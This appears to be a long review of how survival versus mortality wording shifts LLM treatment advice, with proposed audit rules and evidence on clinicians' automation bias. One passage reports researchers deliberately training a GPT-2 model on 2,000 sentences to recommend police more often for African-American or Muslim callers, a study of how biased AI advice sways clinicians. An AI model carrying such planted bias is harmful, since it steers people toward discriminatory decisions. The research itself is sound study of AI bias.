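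In Macchi and Zulato's replication with 150 students, 81.3% chose surgery under survival wording and 20.0% under mortality wording. The effect appeared both in students of medicine and statistics and in students from other departments. Several participants complained that the deaths added up to more than 100.

The second study had 180 students. With running totals, the share choosing surgery fell from 64.4% under survival wording to 22.2% under mortality wording. For another group, the mortality version listed only new deaths (10 during treatment, 22 more by one year and 34 more by five years), and the shift almost disappeared, with shares of 73.3% and 71.1%.

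A third study gave 430 people only mortality wording, in three formats.

| Deaths listed for surgery | Chose surgery | Thought the numbers were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Running totals (10, 32, 66) | 17.0% | 51.8% |
| New deaths (10, 22 more, 34 more) | 68.5% | 11.4% |
| Deaths in each period (10, 22, 34) | 59.1% | 10.7% |

Of the 117 people who chose radiation after reading running totals, 45.3% said they did so for its long-term benefit, although surgery leaves more patients alive after five years.

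These results challenge Tversky and Kahneman's view that the shift comes mainly from the figures for deaths during treatment. Listing new deaths left those figures unchanged, yet the shift nearly disappeared. But only 45 people read each version of that format, so the study could have missed a shift of up to about 20 points. Macchi and Zulato also accept that misunderstanding is only one possible interpretation. This misunderstanding cannot explain framing effects when a case gives a single death rate for each treatment, as in the Geneva survey of doctors, because there are no running totals to add.

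A large language model might make the same mistake when reading a template or a colleague's note. The changed answer is still an error, because a wrong total, unlike a clue about whether a death rate is unusual, cannot justify different advice. But the cause is poor comprehension, so a clearer list of deaths may fix it. An auditor can check for this by asking the system how many of the 100 patients are alive after five years.

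### A rule for auditors

A system must give two descriptions the same answer if they share the event, time horizon, denominator (the group of patients the figure is based on) and exact figure, and if neither adds a cue. Survival and mortality wording share an exact figure when the two numbers add up to the whole group, such as 90 survivors and 10 deaths among 100 patients. A cue is anything else that could reasonably affect the choice, such as the phrase "as many as" or a colleague's decision to mention deaths.

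The following pairs show how the rule works. The figures in each pair come from a source with a fixed format, so the choice of wording provides no extra information.

| First description | Second description | Must the answers match? |
|---|---|---|
| Of 100 patients who had surgery, exactly 90 survived treatment | Of 100 patients who had surgery, exactly 10 died during treatment | Yes |
| Of 100 patients who had surgery, exactly 90 survived treatment; 68 of them were alive at one year and 34 at five years | Of 100 patients who had surgery, exactly 10 died during treatment, 22 more by one year and 34 more by five years | Yes |
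| The drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by 25% | The drug cuts the risk of a heart attack from 4% to 3% | No, because the first omits the baseline risk |
| 90 of 100 patients survive surgery | 32 of 100 patients die within a year of surgery | No, because the time horizons differ |

In the pair with three dates, the numbers describe the same patients, though they look less alike than in the first pair. The deaths add up to 66, which leaves 34 people alive after five years.

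Adding the 4% baseline to the first heart attack description would repair that pair.

Both statements about surgery in the last row can be true, but 22 patients die between the end of treatment and the end of the first year. A system that recommends surgery after the first statement but is less definite after the second may be responding correctly to those deaths, while one that gives the same advice both times may be failing to account for them. The auditor should leave such pairs out of the test, since neither result would show how the system responds to wording.

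Even when a pair passes the rule, one changed answer does not prove that the wording caused the change, because a language model can also give different answers to identical text. The auditor needs several answers to each version to distinguish a framing effect from this variation.

### Why consistent advice can still be wrong

Invariance requires answers to agree, but it does not determine which answer is right. Suppose an auditor tests a system on two versions of each of 100 cases, one worded in terms of survival and the other in terms of mortality. Each case has one correct answer, and the system switches between "yes" and "no" in 10 cases. One answer in each of those 10 cases must be wrong, so at least 10 of the 200 answers are wrong. The 180 answers to the other cases could all be right or all be wrong.

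Some ways of making a system consistent could make its advice worse. A system that recommends surgery to everyone never changes its answer, even for a patient too frail to survive the operation. A developer could also convert every case to running totals of deaths so that the original wording no longer mattered. If the system then misread the totals, as many of Macchi and Zulato's participants did, it would consistently recommend radiation for a long-term benefit that radiation does not have. An auditor therefore also has to compare the advice with an outside standard, such as a clinical guideline or the judgment of specialists who have reviewed the full case.

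## Whether AI treatment advice shifts between survival and mortality wording

LLMs can give different treatment advice when only the wording of a case changes, but the size of the shift varies widely across models and question types. In an early test, GPT-4 recommended lung cancer surgery far less often when given mortality figures rather than survival figures. In a broader test of newer models, answers rarely flipped between "yes" and "no". More often, a model gave a firm answer under one wording and answered "uncertain" under the other.

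### GPT-4 and the lung cancer case

Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence*, ran the first direct test. They chose ten biases known from research on medical decisions and wrote a short case for each, in two versions with the same clinical facts. They told OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini-1.0-Pro to answer as 500 different clinicians, each with a given specialty, years in practice, gender and place of work. Every synthetic clinician answered both versions of every case.

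GPT-4 recommended surgery in 75% of its replies under survival wording and 12% under mortality wording, according to Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*. The shift was 63 percentage points, compared with 34 for physicians in earlier research. Gemini-1.0-Pro showed no framing effect in the same case.

The 34 points match the figures often quoted for physicians in the 1982 lung cancer experiment. If the number comes from that experiment, the difference in task may explain part of the gap. Those physicians chose for themselves, while the synthetic clinicians advised a patient. In Peng, He and colleagues' experiment, wording influenced students more when they advised a patient than when they chose for themselves.

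GPT-4 wrote the replies for all 500 personas, so the personas are not equivalent to 500 doctors. The large number makes the estimate for GPT-4 more precise but does not show that other models would behave the same way. GPT-4 was biased regardless of the personas' characteristics, such as experience or location.

Poor arithmetic does not seem to explain GPT-4's result. In another of the ten cases, GPT-4 had to work out the probability of disease after a screening test, which clinicians often get wrong because they ignore how common the disease is. Petrova reports that it answered correctly 94% of the time when the disease was common and 93% when it was rare.

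Both models date from 2023, and their developers have since replaced them several times. The 63-point shift shows that an LLM can be more sensitive to wording than physicians are, but it is not an estimate of the shift in a system that a hospital might buy now.

### Reasoning models that rarely vary their answers

Unlike conversational models such as GPT-4, which answer directly, reasoning models have learned to work through a problem in steps before answering. A follow-up, *Artificial intelligence chain-of-thought reasoning in nuanced medical scenarios*, gave ten scenarios to reasoning models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google and compared their answers with those of 2,507 physicians.

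One model mitigated six of the ten biases. Four biases persisted across the models:

- the post hoc fallacy, which treats an earlier event as the cause of a later one
- the decoy effect, in which an inferior extra option changes the choice between the other two
- Occam's razor, the preference for a single diagnosis that explains everything
- hindsight bias

Framing is not among these four, which suggests that wording had less influence on the best-performing model than it had on GPT-4. However, that model gave nearly the same answer every time, a behavior the researchers call intransigence. They measured it with Shannon entropy. For a yes-or-no recommendation, the formula is

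H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

where *p* is the share of replies that recommend the treatment. Entropy is 0 when all replies agree and 1 when they are evenly split. GPT-4's replies to the lung cancer case in 2024 would score 0.81 under survival wording and 0.53 under mortality wording. A model that recommends surgery every time scores 0 under both, and its net shift is also 0.

Identical answers are desirable when the evidence clearly favors one treatment, but not when the choice depends on the patient's values, as in the lung cancer case. The reasoning models' answers also differed significantly from the physicians' in all ten scenarios. An auditor who finds no shift should therefore check what share of answers recommended the treatment. If that share was close to 0% or 100% under both wordings, the case may have been too one-sided to reveal an effect.

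Reasoning also did not consistently prevent other medical biases in Llama-3.3-70B or Qwen3-32B. *LLM Reasoning Does Not Protect Against Clinical Cognitive Biases* compared each model with a reasoning version of itself across 1,273 clinical cases and seven biases.

### Advice that moves to and from "uncertain"

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models on 240 scenarios, 60 in each of four domains: healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights. GPT-5 drafted candidate scenarios, and people selected, refined and checked them.

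In each scenario, a user is considering an action with a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of success. The gain version states the chance that the action will lead to a good outcome, and the loss version states the chance that it will not. For example, a treatment that a doctor recommended for a chronic condition has a 60% chance of leading to a positive health outcome in the gain version and a 40% chance of not doing so in the loss version. The model had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and rate the risk of the action from 1 to 5.

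The team analyzed 6,644 complete sets of answers, each from one model about one scenario at one probability. The recommendation changed category in 32.4% of the sets and reversed directly in 0.63%. Of the changes, 98.1% involved an "uncertain" answer.

| Gain wording | Loss wording | Sets | Share of all sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | No | 1,301 | 19.6% |
| Yes | Uncertain | 681 | 10.2% |
| Other changes to or from "uncertain" | | 129 | 1.9% |
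| Direct reversals in either direction | | 42 | 0.6% |
| Same answer | Same answer | 4,491 | 67.6% |

In at least 92% of the changed sets, loss wording produced the more negative answer. These counts also imply that loss wording lowered the share of "yes" answers by 8 to 11 percentage points and raised the share of "no" answers by 17 to 20 points, depending on the direction of the less common changes. An auditor who counted only "yes" answers would miss most of this shift.

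In a clinic, an "uncertain" answer leaves the decision open, while a "no" may lead the clinician to drop the treatment. The models' explanations changed too. Three annotators, who did not know which wording the model had received, rated 140 pairs of responses from 1 to 5. With loss wording, their average rating rose from 3.24 to 3.51 for how risky the action sounded and from 3.23 to 3.55 for how directly the response guided the user. The annotators agreed with each other only moderately.

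All seven models changed their advice with the wording, but by very different amounts.

| Model | Changed category | Direct reversal | Increase in risk rating under loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 1.98% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.47% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.21% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.21% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.43% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.00% | 0.20 |
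| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.11% | 0.12 |

GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, raises the overall figure. The average for the other six is about 27%.

The effect of loss wording also depended on the stated probability. Averaged across models, loss wording raised the risk rating by 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20%, but by only 0.11 points when it was 80%. One possible reason is that loss wording shows a larger number in the first case (an 80% chance of failure) than in the second (20%).

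This trend may not apply to an operation with 90% survival, because the scenarios stop at 80% and describe only one action, while the lung cancer problem compares two treatments.

Random variation explains little of the effect. Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a conversational style and ran each version three times on each of three models. Answers disagreed in 7.1% of comparisons when the wording was the same and in 34.3% when it was opposite. When one sentence stated both the survival and mortality probabilities, the share of matched answers that differed fell to 6.7%.

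By contrast, most of the inconsistency that Yun and colleagues found in answers to positive and negative medical questions also appeared when the question stayed the same. Differences between the two experiments may explain this. Yun's models wrote free-text answers about trial abstracts, so they had evidence to draw on and more ways to vary. Zhang's team gave its models only a probability and three possible answers, and set the temperature, which controls random variation, to zero.

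The conversational test also changed the order of the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed category in 14.1% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 32.0%, although Claude had been the more consistent of the two in the main test. Chance may have contributed because the conversational test used fewer scenarios, but the result is a reason not to choose a clinical model by its rank on one benchmark.

These figures do not measure how often survival and mortality wording changes treatment advice. The healthcare prompts refer to a "positive health outcome" without giving survival rates, a time horizon or an alternative treatment. The team also reports the four domains together, so the rate for healthcare alone could differ from 32.4%.

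### Tests with fuller clinical cases

Two studies with more clinical detail found that presentation can still change advice, although neither compared survival with mortality wording.

*The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude 67 cases of unruptured brain aneurysms. A hospital's specialist team had recommended observation in 49 cases and intervention in 18. None of the models hedged on its recommendation when the case was written in the third person. When the case was written in the voice of a patient anxious about treatment, Claude hedged in 13 cases. ChatGPT hedged in at most one case in any version. All three models also recommended surgical clipping less often when the patient spoke in the first person.

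The shift toward hedging resembles the changes involving "uncertain" in Zhang's test. A patient's anxiety about treatment is new information that could justify different advice, so this shift is not a pure framing effect.

*Beyond Binary Audits* (2026) changed how a question about opioid prescribing presented the decision, without changing the clinical facts. The correct answer was a low dose, defined as one week's supply. The change lowered GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy by 0.325 on a scale from 0 to 1. Giving models access to clinical guidelines did not by itself remove the effect, so a hospital can't assume that a system is resistant to wording because it consults guidelines. The effect also persisted when clinical risk factors were added to the cases. In those cases, GPT-5.4 chose a two-week "medium" supply for 54.8% of items.

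### Choices between gambles

Research on gambles suggests that reasoning models are much less sensitive than conversational models to whether outcomes are gains or losses. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 LLMs with 360 people. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly chose the option with the higher expected payoff (the sum of each outcome multiplied by its probability), and did so about as consistently for losses as for gains. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were highly sensitive to the difference, more so than the people.

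However, the loss versions in this experiment changed the outcomes in the gain versions rather than just rewording them. One gain version offered a choice between an 80% chance of winning $5,000 and a certain gain of $3,500. In the loss version, the same sums were losses.

| Version | Expected payoff of the gamble | Certain payoff | Better option by expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | $4,000 | $3,500 | Gamble |
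| Loss | −$4,000 | −$3,500 | Certain loss |

A model that maximizes expected payoff should therefore switch from the gamble to the certain option, and Ge and colleagues' consistency measure rewards that switch. But in a matched pair, the survival and mortality wordings describe the same facts, so the model's answer should stay the same. The experiment is strong evidence that reasoning models calculate payoffs reliably, but only indirect evidence about how they respond to a reworded medical case.

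Chandramouli and Gernand reworded the same outcomes but tested only models that answered directly, so they switched off the reasoning step in Gemini 2.5 Flash. To see whether more information would reduce the models' initial gaps of 27 to 79 points, they let each model open up to two, three or four cards with details such as cost, timing and the worst case.

| Model | Gap with no cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
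|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

The cards reduced the gap in most cases but rarely removed it. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a gap only if its whole 95% confidence interval lay within 10 points of zero. Of the 18 results with cards, only GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two met that standard. GPT-4o-mini ended with a larger gap than it had without cards.

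The reductions in the framing gap may overstate the benefit of extra information. Most of the added details counted against the gamble, so they favored the safe option under either wording. Adding the cards also changed the prompt format. Even without cards, the gap varied between paraphrases of the same scenarios, by 7 to 50 points depending on the model.

### Why reasoning may help with gambles but not with advice

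The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro seem to conflict. Ge and colleagues found it among the reasoning models insensitive to gains and losses, yet its advice changed category in 32.6% of Zhang's sets. GPT-5's advice changed category in 33.4% of the sets, although Ge and colleagues found its successor, GPT-5.1, insensitive too.

A likely explanation is that a model can calculate which option is better in a choice between sums of money, but not in a treatment decision. An 80% chance of $5,000 is worth more on average than a certain $3,500, however the choice is worded. A request for treatment advice usually leaves out information needed for such a calculation.

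Suppose a successful treatment is worth 1 to a patient, and its side effects, cost and inconvenience impose a burden of *c* whether or not it works. The patient should accept the treatment if its chance of success is greater than *c*. With a 60% chance of success, the answer is "yes" if *c* is 0.3 and "no" if *c* is 0.8. Zhang's prompts do not give *c*, so a model must assume a value or answer "uncertain". The wording may influence the value the model assumes, even though it does not change the calculation.

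*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) offers some evidence for this explanation. Payne gave five models stories about business, careers, sport and international conflict, in which three options had the same expected payoff but different risks, so calculation alone could not identify a best option. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 worked out the expected payoffs in about 85% of its answers to the military stories, but still took significantly more risk in the loss version of two of them. Claude Sonnet 4's choices also shifted between versions, with its reasoning mode on or off. When Payne replaced the stories with mathematical symbols, o3 and GPT-4o rated the options as equal every time.

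Payne's stories changed more than the wording, though. In the sports story, the team is tied in the gain version but trails by 15 points with two minutes left in the loss version. A team that far behind has good reason to gamble. The experiment shows that reasoning models respond to the story around a calculation, but it doesn't show that each response was a mistake.

The difference in answer format is a second possible explanation. Ge's models had to choose A or B, while Zhang's could also answer "uncertain", and nearly all the changes were to or from that answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro switched directly between "yes" and "no" in only 0.21% of sets. If it had been forced to choose, it might have seemed steadier, or it might have reversed more often.

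An experiment could test the first explanation by stating the patient's values. For example, the lung cancer case could say that the patient cares only about early deaths and five-year survival, and gives an early death 1.1 times the weight of a five-year survivor. Surgery's 10 extra early deaths then count as 11 against its 12 extra survivors, which favors surgery under either wording. If a reasoning model's recommendation still changed with the wording, the lack of stated values could not fully explain the change.

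### Possible causes of the shift

#### Imitation of human text

LLMs may learn framing effects from the human writing in their training data. GPT-4 shifted in the same direction as the physicians in the lung cancer case, and the effect in Payne's experiment disappeared when symbols replaced language. But the models do not simply copy people, since Gemini-1.0-Pro showed no framing effect in the lung cancer case, and Petrova reports that some of its other biases ran opposite to people's.

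A model may also have learned a pattern from a famous problem. With cards available, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in 73% of runs and GPT-4o in 66% when an outbreak scenario said that 400 people would die. In every other scenario, both chose it in at least 96.7% of runs. Chandramouli and Gernand note that this scenario resembles the 1981 disease problem, but they could not tell whether the models were responding to a familiar text or to the mention of deaths. The lung cancer case raises the same doubt because researchers have reprinted it for decades.

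Developers first pretrain an LLM on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples, often instructions with good answers. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) left open which stage produces cognitive biases. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) examined 32 biases by fine-tuning the same pretrained models with different random seeds, then separating the influence of the instruction data from that of pretraining. It concluded that the biases originate mainly in pretraining and that fine-tuning modifies them.

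Fine-tuning does not always weaken framing effects. *CogBias* (2026) cites 2024 research in which models trained to follow instructions were sometimes more sensitive to gain and loss wording.

#### Mathematical training

Training in mathematical reasoning seems to reduce sensitivity, at least for gambles. Ge and colleagues compared open models of the same family and size that differed in training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose almost at random between losses, while the mathematical version, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, was highly consistent. They found similar contrasts in the larger Qwen3-30B and in Olmo-3-7B.

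In the Olmo models, the contrast was already present after the first stage of fine-tuning, and later stages did not change it systematically. The researchers therefore hypothesize that the worked examples in that first stage matter most.

In most of the conversational models, asking for a one-sentence explanation brought choices closer to the highest expected payoff, but asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them away again. Step-by-step answers can still help with other tasks. In *More or Less Wrong* (2025), they greatly reduced errors caused by words such as "more" and "less" in comparison problems, though the wording still had some effect. The improvement was less reliable when models had to put their reasoning and answer into fixed fields.

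That finding may be relevant to Zhang's results, because those models also had to fill in fixed fields, with the recommendation first and the explanation last. A conversational model therefore had to give its recommendation before writing any reasoning. This could have contributed to GPT-4o-mini's high rate, but it can't explain the changes in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before it fills in the fields.

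#### Wording as a clue

A model may also treat the choice of words as information. In Zhang's loss versions, users say that an action may not work, without giving the source of the probability. A reader could reasonably infer that such a user has doubts, in which case more cautious advice might suit them. Models' hedging changed when an anxious patient described an aneurysm, which shows that they respond to signs of a patient's feelings.

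People and models may behave similarly for different reasons. Rodman and Zwaan argue in a 2026 editorial, summarized in *Human AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models*, that emotion and context can contribute to human bias, while a model's bias reflects statistical associations in text. Methods that help doctors resist framing may therefore fail with models.

### What remains untested

A search in early December 2026 found no published test of survival and mortality wording on the leading models released that autumn. The studies above tested models as recent as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whose developers have since released more capable ones. Newer models may be less affected by the wording, but the high rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro show that better reasoning does not guarantee this.

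The search also found no such test of a clinical product in use. A product may look up guidelines, follow a developer's standing instructions and draw on a patient's record. Any of these could strengthen or weaken the effect of wording, so a result for the underlying model may not hold for the product.

The lung cancer experiment used a realistic treatment choice but tested old models. Zhang's experiment tested newer models but included no survival data. An experiment that tested current models on new cases, with exact survival figures at several dates and a stated set of patient values, would show much more about the risk to patients.

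Even that experiment would not show how often wording changes care. Rodman and Zwaan argue that finding a bias in a written case shows that it can happen but doesn't measure how often it happens in a clinic. They recommend testing whether clinicians make better decisions with a model than without one. The result depends on how clinicians respond to the model's advice.

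## How the system's wording affects the clinician who reads it

A shift in a model's advice affects a patient only if it changes what the clinician does. Suppose a clinician chooses surgery for 80% of patients when the system recommends it and for 40% when it doesn't. If describing outcomes as mortality rates lowers the system's rate of recommending surgery by 10 percentage points, the share of patients who have surgery falls by 4 points (a tenth of the 40-point gap). The drop would be 10 points if the clinician always followed the system and zero if the clinician ignored it.

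A system can also give the same recommendation every time but frame it differently. It might recommend surgery for both wordings of a question but add "90 of 100 patients survive" to one answer and "10 of 100 patients die" to the other. An audit that compared only the recommendations would miss this difference, although physicians who read those two sentences may choose differently, as they do in written cases.

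### How readily clinicians accept advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice too readily, even when other information contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). The review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

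A 2025 randomized trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, found a smaller effect with an LLM. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered recommendations. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

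NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted the model, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger than the average effect. But a real system may not make serious errors in half of its cases, as the one in the trial did. The trial shows that trained physicians can follow bad advice, but it doesn't measure how often they do so at work.

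Evidence from real consultations is mixed. In the randomized trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of physicians whose patients had used the chatbot from those of other physicians. Diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly either. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a month-long experiment that randomized patients' access to a chatbot across more than 10,000 outpatient visits to a public hospital in China. The chatbot tended to steer patients away from medication and toward diagnostic tests, and decisions in the consultations shifted the same way. This shows that a consistent tendency in AI advice can affect care, but it doesn't measure physicians' trust in a decision support system, because the advice reached them through their patients.

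Clinicians may not notice how a system's wording influences them. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs for a series of patients. AI suggestions significantly changed the doses, but adding a simple explanation had no further effect. How useful the doctors found the explanations did not correlate with whether the explanations changed their prescriptions. An auditor should therefore record what clinicians choose instead of asking them whether the wording affected them.

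### Instructions and descriptive flags

The phrasing of advice can affect how closely people follow it. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline about a man in a mental health emergency, then chose whether to send medical help or call the police. Participants were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied the man's race and religion.

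Some participants received no AI advice. The others saw advice from one of two versions of GPT-2, an early language model. One version was much more likely to suggest calling the police if the man was African-American or Muslim. The researchers had created this bias by training the model on just 2,000 short sentences. The advice appeared either as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or as a flag for risk of violence.

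The table gives the clinicians' results as odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals for the main comparisons. A value above 1 means higher odds of calling the police.

| Advice | Clinicians | African-American v white men | Muslim men v religion not mentioned | Effect of advice to call the police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102 | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) | |
| Unbiased instruction | 87 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 2.74 (1.76–4.25) |
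| Biased instruction | 90 | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) | 2.82 (1.81–4.40) |
| Unbiased flag | 80 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.57 (1.04–2.38) |
| Biased flag | 79 | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) | 0.87 (0.57–1.33) |

Clinicians showed no significant bias when they made decisions without the system. Biased instructions from the system made their decisions biased, but biased flags did not. Non-experts showed the same pattern, so clinical training gave little protection against biased instructions.

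The last column is the strongest evidence that phrasing mattered, because the intervals for biased instructions and biased flags do not overlap there. The evidence on race alone is weaker because the interval for biased flags extends to 1.65, so the flags could have had as large an effect as the instructions. Clinicians followed flags from the unbiased model to some extent. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model may have called for the police so often that clinicians stopped finding its flags reasonable.

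In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, loss wording made the models' responses sound more negative and more directive. If clinicians follow directive advice more closely, phrasing a question in terms of mortality could change the recommendation and also make clinicians more likely to follow it.

Few later experiments have tested how phrasing affects clinicians. The 2026 review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found only two studies of communication style. It also describes a study in which showing the system's certainty improved clinicians' diagnoses overall, but their performance fell when the displayed certainty was high.

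An experiment on sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, complicates the case for flags. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared three kinds of AI advice with no advice. The type of advice significantly affected the quality of decisions, which was highest with the most prescriptive type.

| Advice | Odds ratio for a good decision, compared with no advice | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
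|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended treatment | 1.69 | 1.10–2.58 | 0.077 |
| Options to consider | 1.08 | 0.72–1.63 | 0.98 |
| Options to avoid | 0.81 | 0.54–1.22 | 0.74 |

The study found no statistically significant difference between any of the three and no advice. Still, clinicians who saw a recommended treatment did relatively well, even though following every recommendation would have given poor results. They may have found a specific proposal easier to reject than a list of options. The results may differ from Adam's because the sepsis decisions were complex, while Adam's participants faced a simple choice outside ordinary medical treatment. A hospital would need to test whether softer phrasing is safer in its own system.

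### How explanations change diagnostic accuracy

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested the format of the explanation. In the study, 101 radiologists in the United States, with an average of 13.6 years of experience, each assessed 20 real cases with scans, for 2,020 assessments in all. One group worked without an LLM. The other groups saw advice from GPT-4 as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

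| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no support, in percentage points (95% CI) | Followed the advice when diagnosis and explanation were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 30.6% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% for the top answer, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

Step-by-step explanations raised accuracy by 12.2 points and outperformed the other two formats. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists recognize errors. The last column supports this only in comparison with the list of five, because radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a bare diagnosis.

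Part of the gain may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The gain remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. It was not significant when they kept only cases in which every format was right or every format was wrong, though this excluded the cases where the LLM's support made the most difference.

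The experiment concerned diagnosis, so it cannot show whether explanations protect clinicians from the effects of survival or mortality wording in treatment advice. There is some reason to doubt that they do, because radiologists followed GPT-4's correct diagnoses 94.0% of the time when the step-by-step explanation was wrong and 90.8% of the time when it was correct. If clinicians do not check an explanation's facts closely, they may not notice its framing either.

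### Words such as "rare" and "common"

A system can frame a risk in words, without giving a number. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, used questions written as if by patients to ask four LLMs what ten words for probability meant. They compared the answers with the European Commission's definitions for drug side effects and with an earlier analysis of how people understand the words.

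| Word | European Commission | People's average estimate | LLMs' average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01–0.1% | 10.0% | 4.2% |
| Uncommon | 0.1–1% | 17.6% | 11.8% |
| Common | 1–10% | 58.7% | 36.2% |
| Very common | 10% or more | 60.1% | 64.8% |

The LLMs' average for "rare" was 42 times the upper limit of the official definition. Answers also varied between models. For "common", Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 16.5% and Gemini 2.0 gave 65.5%.

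These estimates came from prompts that required a number. With ordinary questions, ChatGPT-4o gave no number 93.5% of the time and Claude 30.9%. Anxious wording multiplied the odds of an answer without a number by 4.63, and a severe condition by 3.25. Vanderbilt Health, where two of the researchers work, notes in its account of the study that patients prefer numbers.

Risk words can cause errors both when an LLM reads them and when it writes them. An LLM that reads "common" on a drug label may treat a 5% risk as if it were about 36%, and then advise against the drug. An LLM that replaces "0.05%" with "rare" leaves the clinician to guess the number. The size of the error could be different in a current product, because doctors may know the official definitions better than the public does and the researchers questioned the models in March 2025. An auditor can look for risk words in the output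 that have no figure beside them.

### Framing that summaries introduce

Clinicians increasingly read an LLM's summary instead of the source. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a summary changes the tone of its source. Four models summarized 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews, and another LLM labeled each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's label differed from the source's in 21.86% of cases on average, with rates ranging from 14.5% for Llama-3-8B to 34.5% for Phi-3-mini, both on the reviews.

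Most of the changes were to or from "neutral", much as most changes in treatment advice were to or from "uncertain". Switches between positive and negative were rare, at no more than 2.2% in either direction for any model. In 5.94% of cases, the summary resembled the beginning of the source noticeably more than the middle.

A changed label does not always mean a bad summary. In one example, a customer praised a tablet's apps and low price but returned it for lack of storage. The summary counted as a shift from neutral to negative, though a reader might think it reported the customer's conclusion fairly. Some changes may be errors by the LLM that assigned the labels. The four models were small or old even in 2025, none of the texts were medical, and the researchers did not test whether the summaries changed anyone's decision. The 21.86% figure is therefore a reason to test clinical summaries,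 but it cannot be used to estimate how many of them are misleading.

Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, compared news summaries from 27 LLMs with summaries written by people. They found that the LLMs' summaries often contained more framing (selective emphasis and omission). Rates of framing were elevated for science and public health.

*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an LLM summarizes the record of a patient with shortness of breath, leaves out a recent change in medication, and joins several unlikely diagnoses into a convincing story. The physician might then spend the visit checking that story and never ask about the medication. A matched-pair test would miss the omission if the summary left out the medication change under both wordings.

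### Should auditors test the model or the clinician using it?

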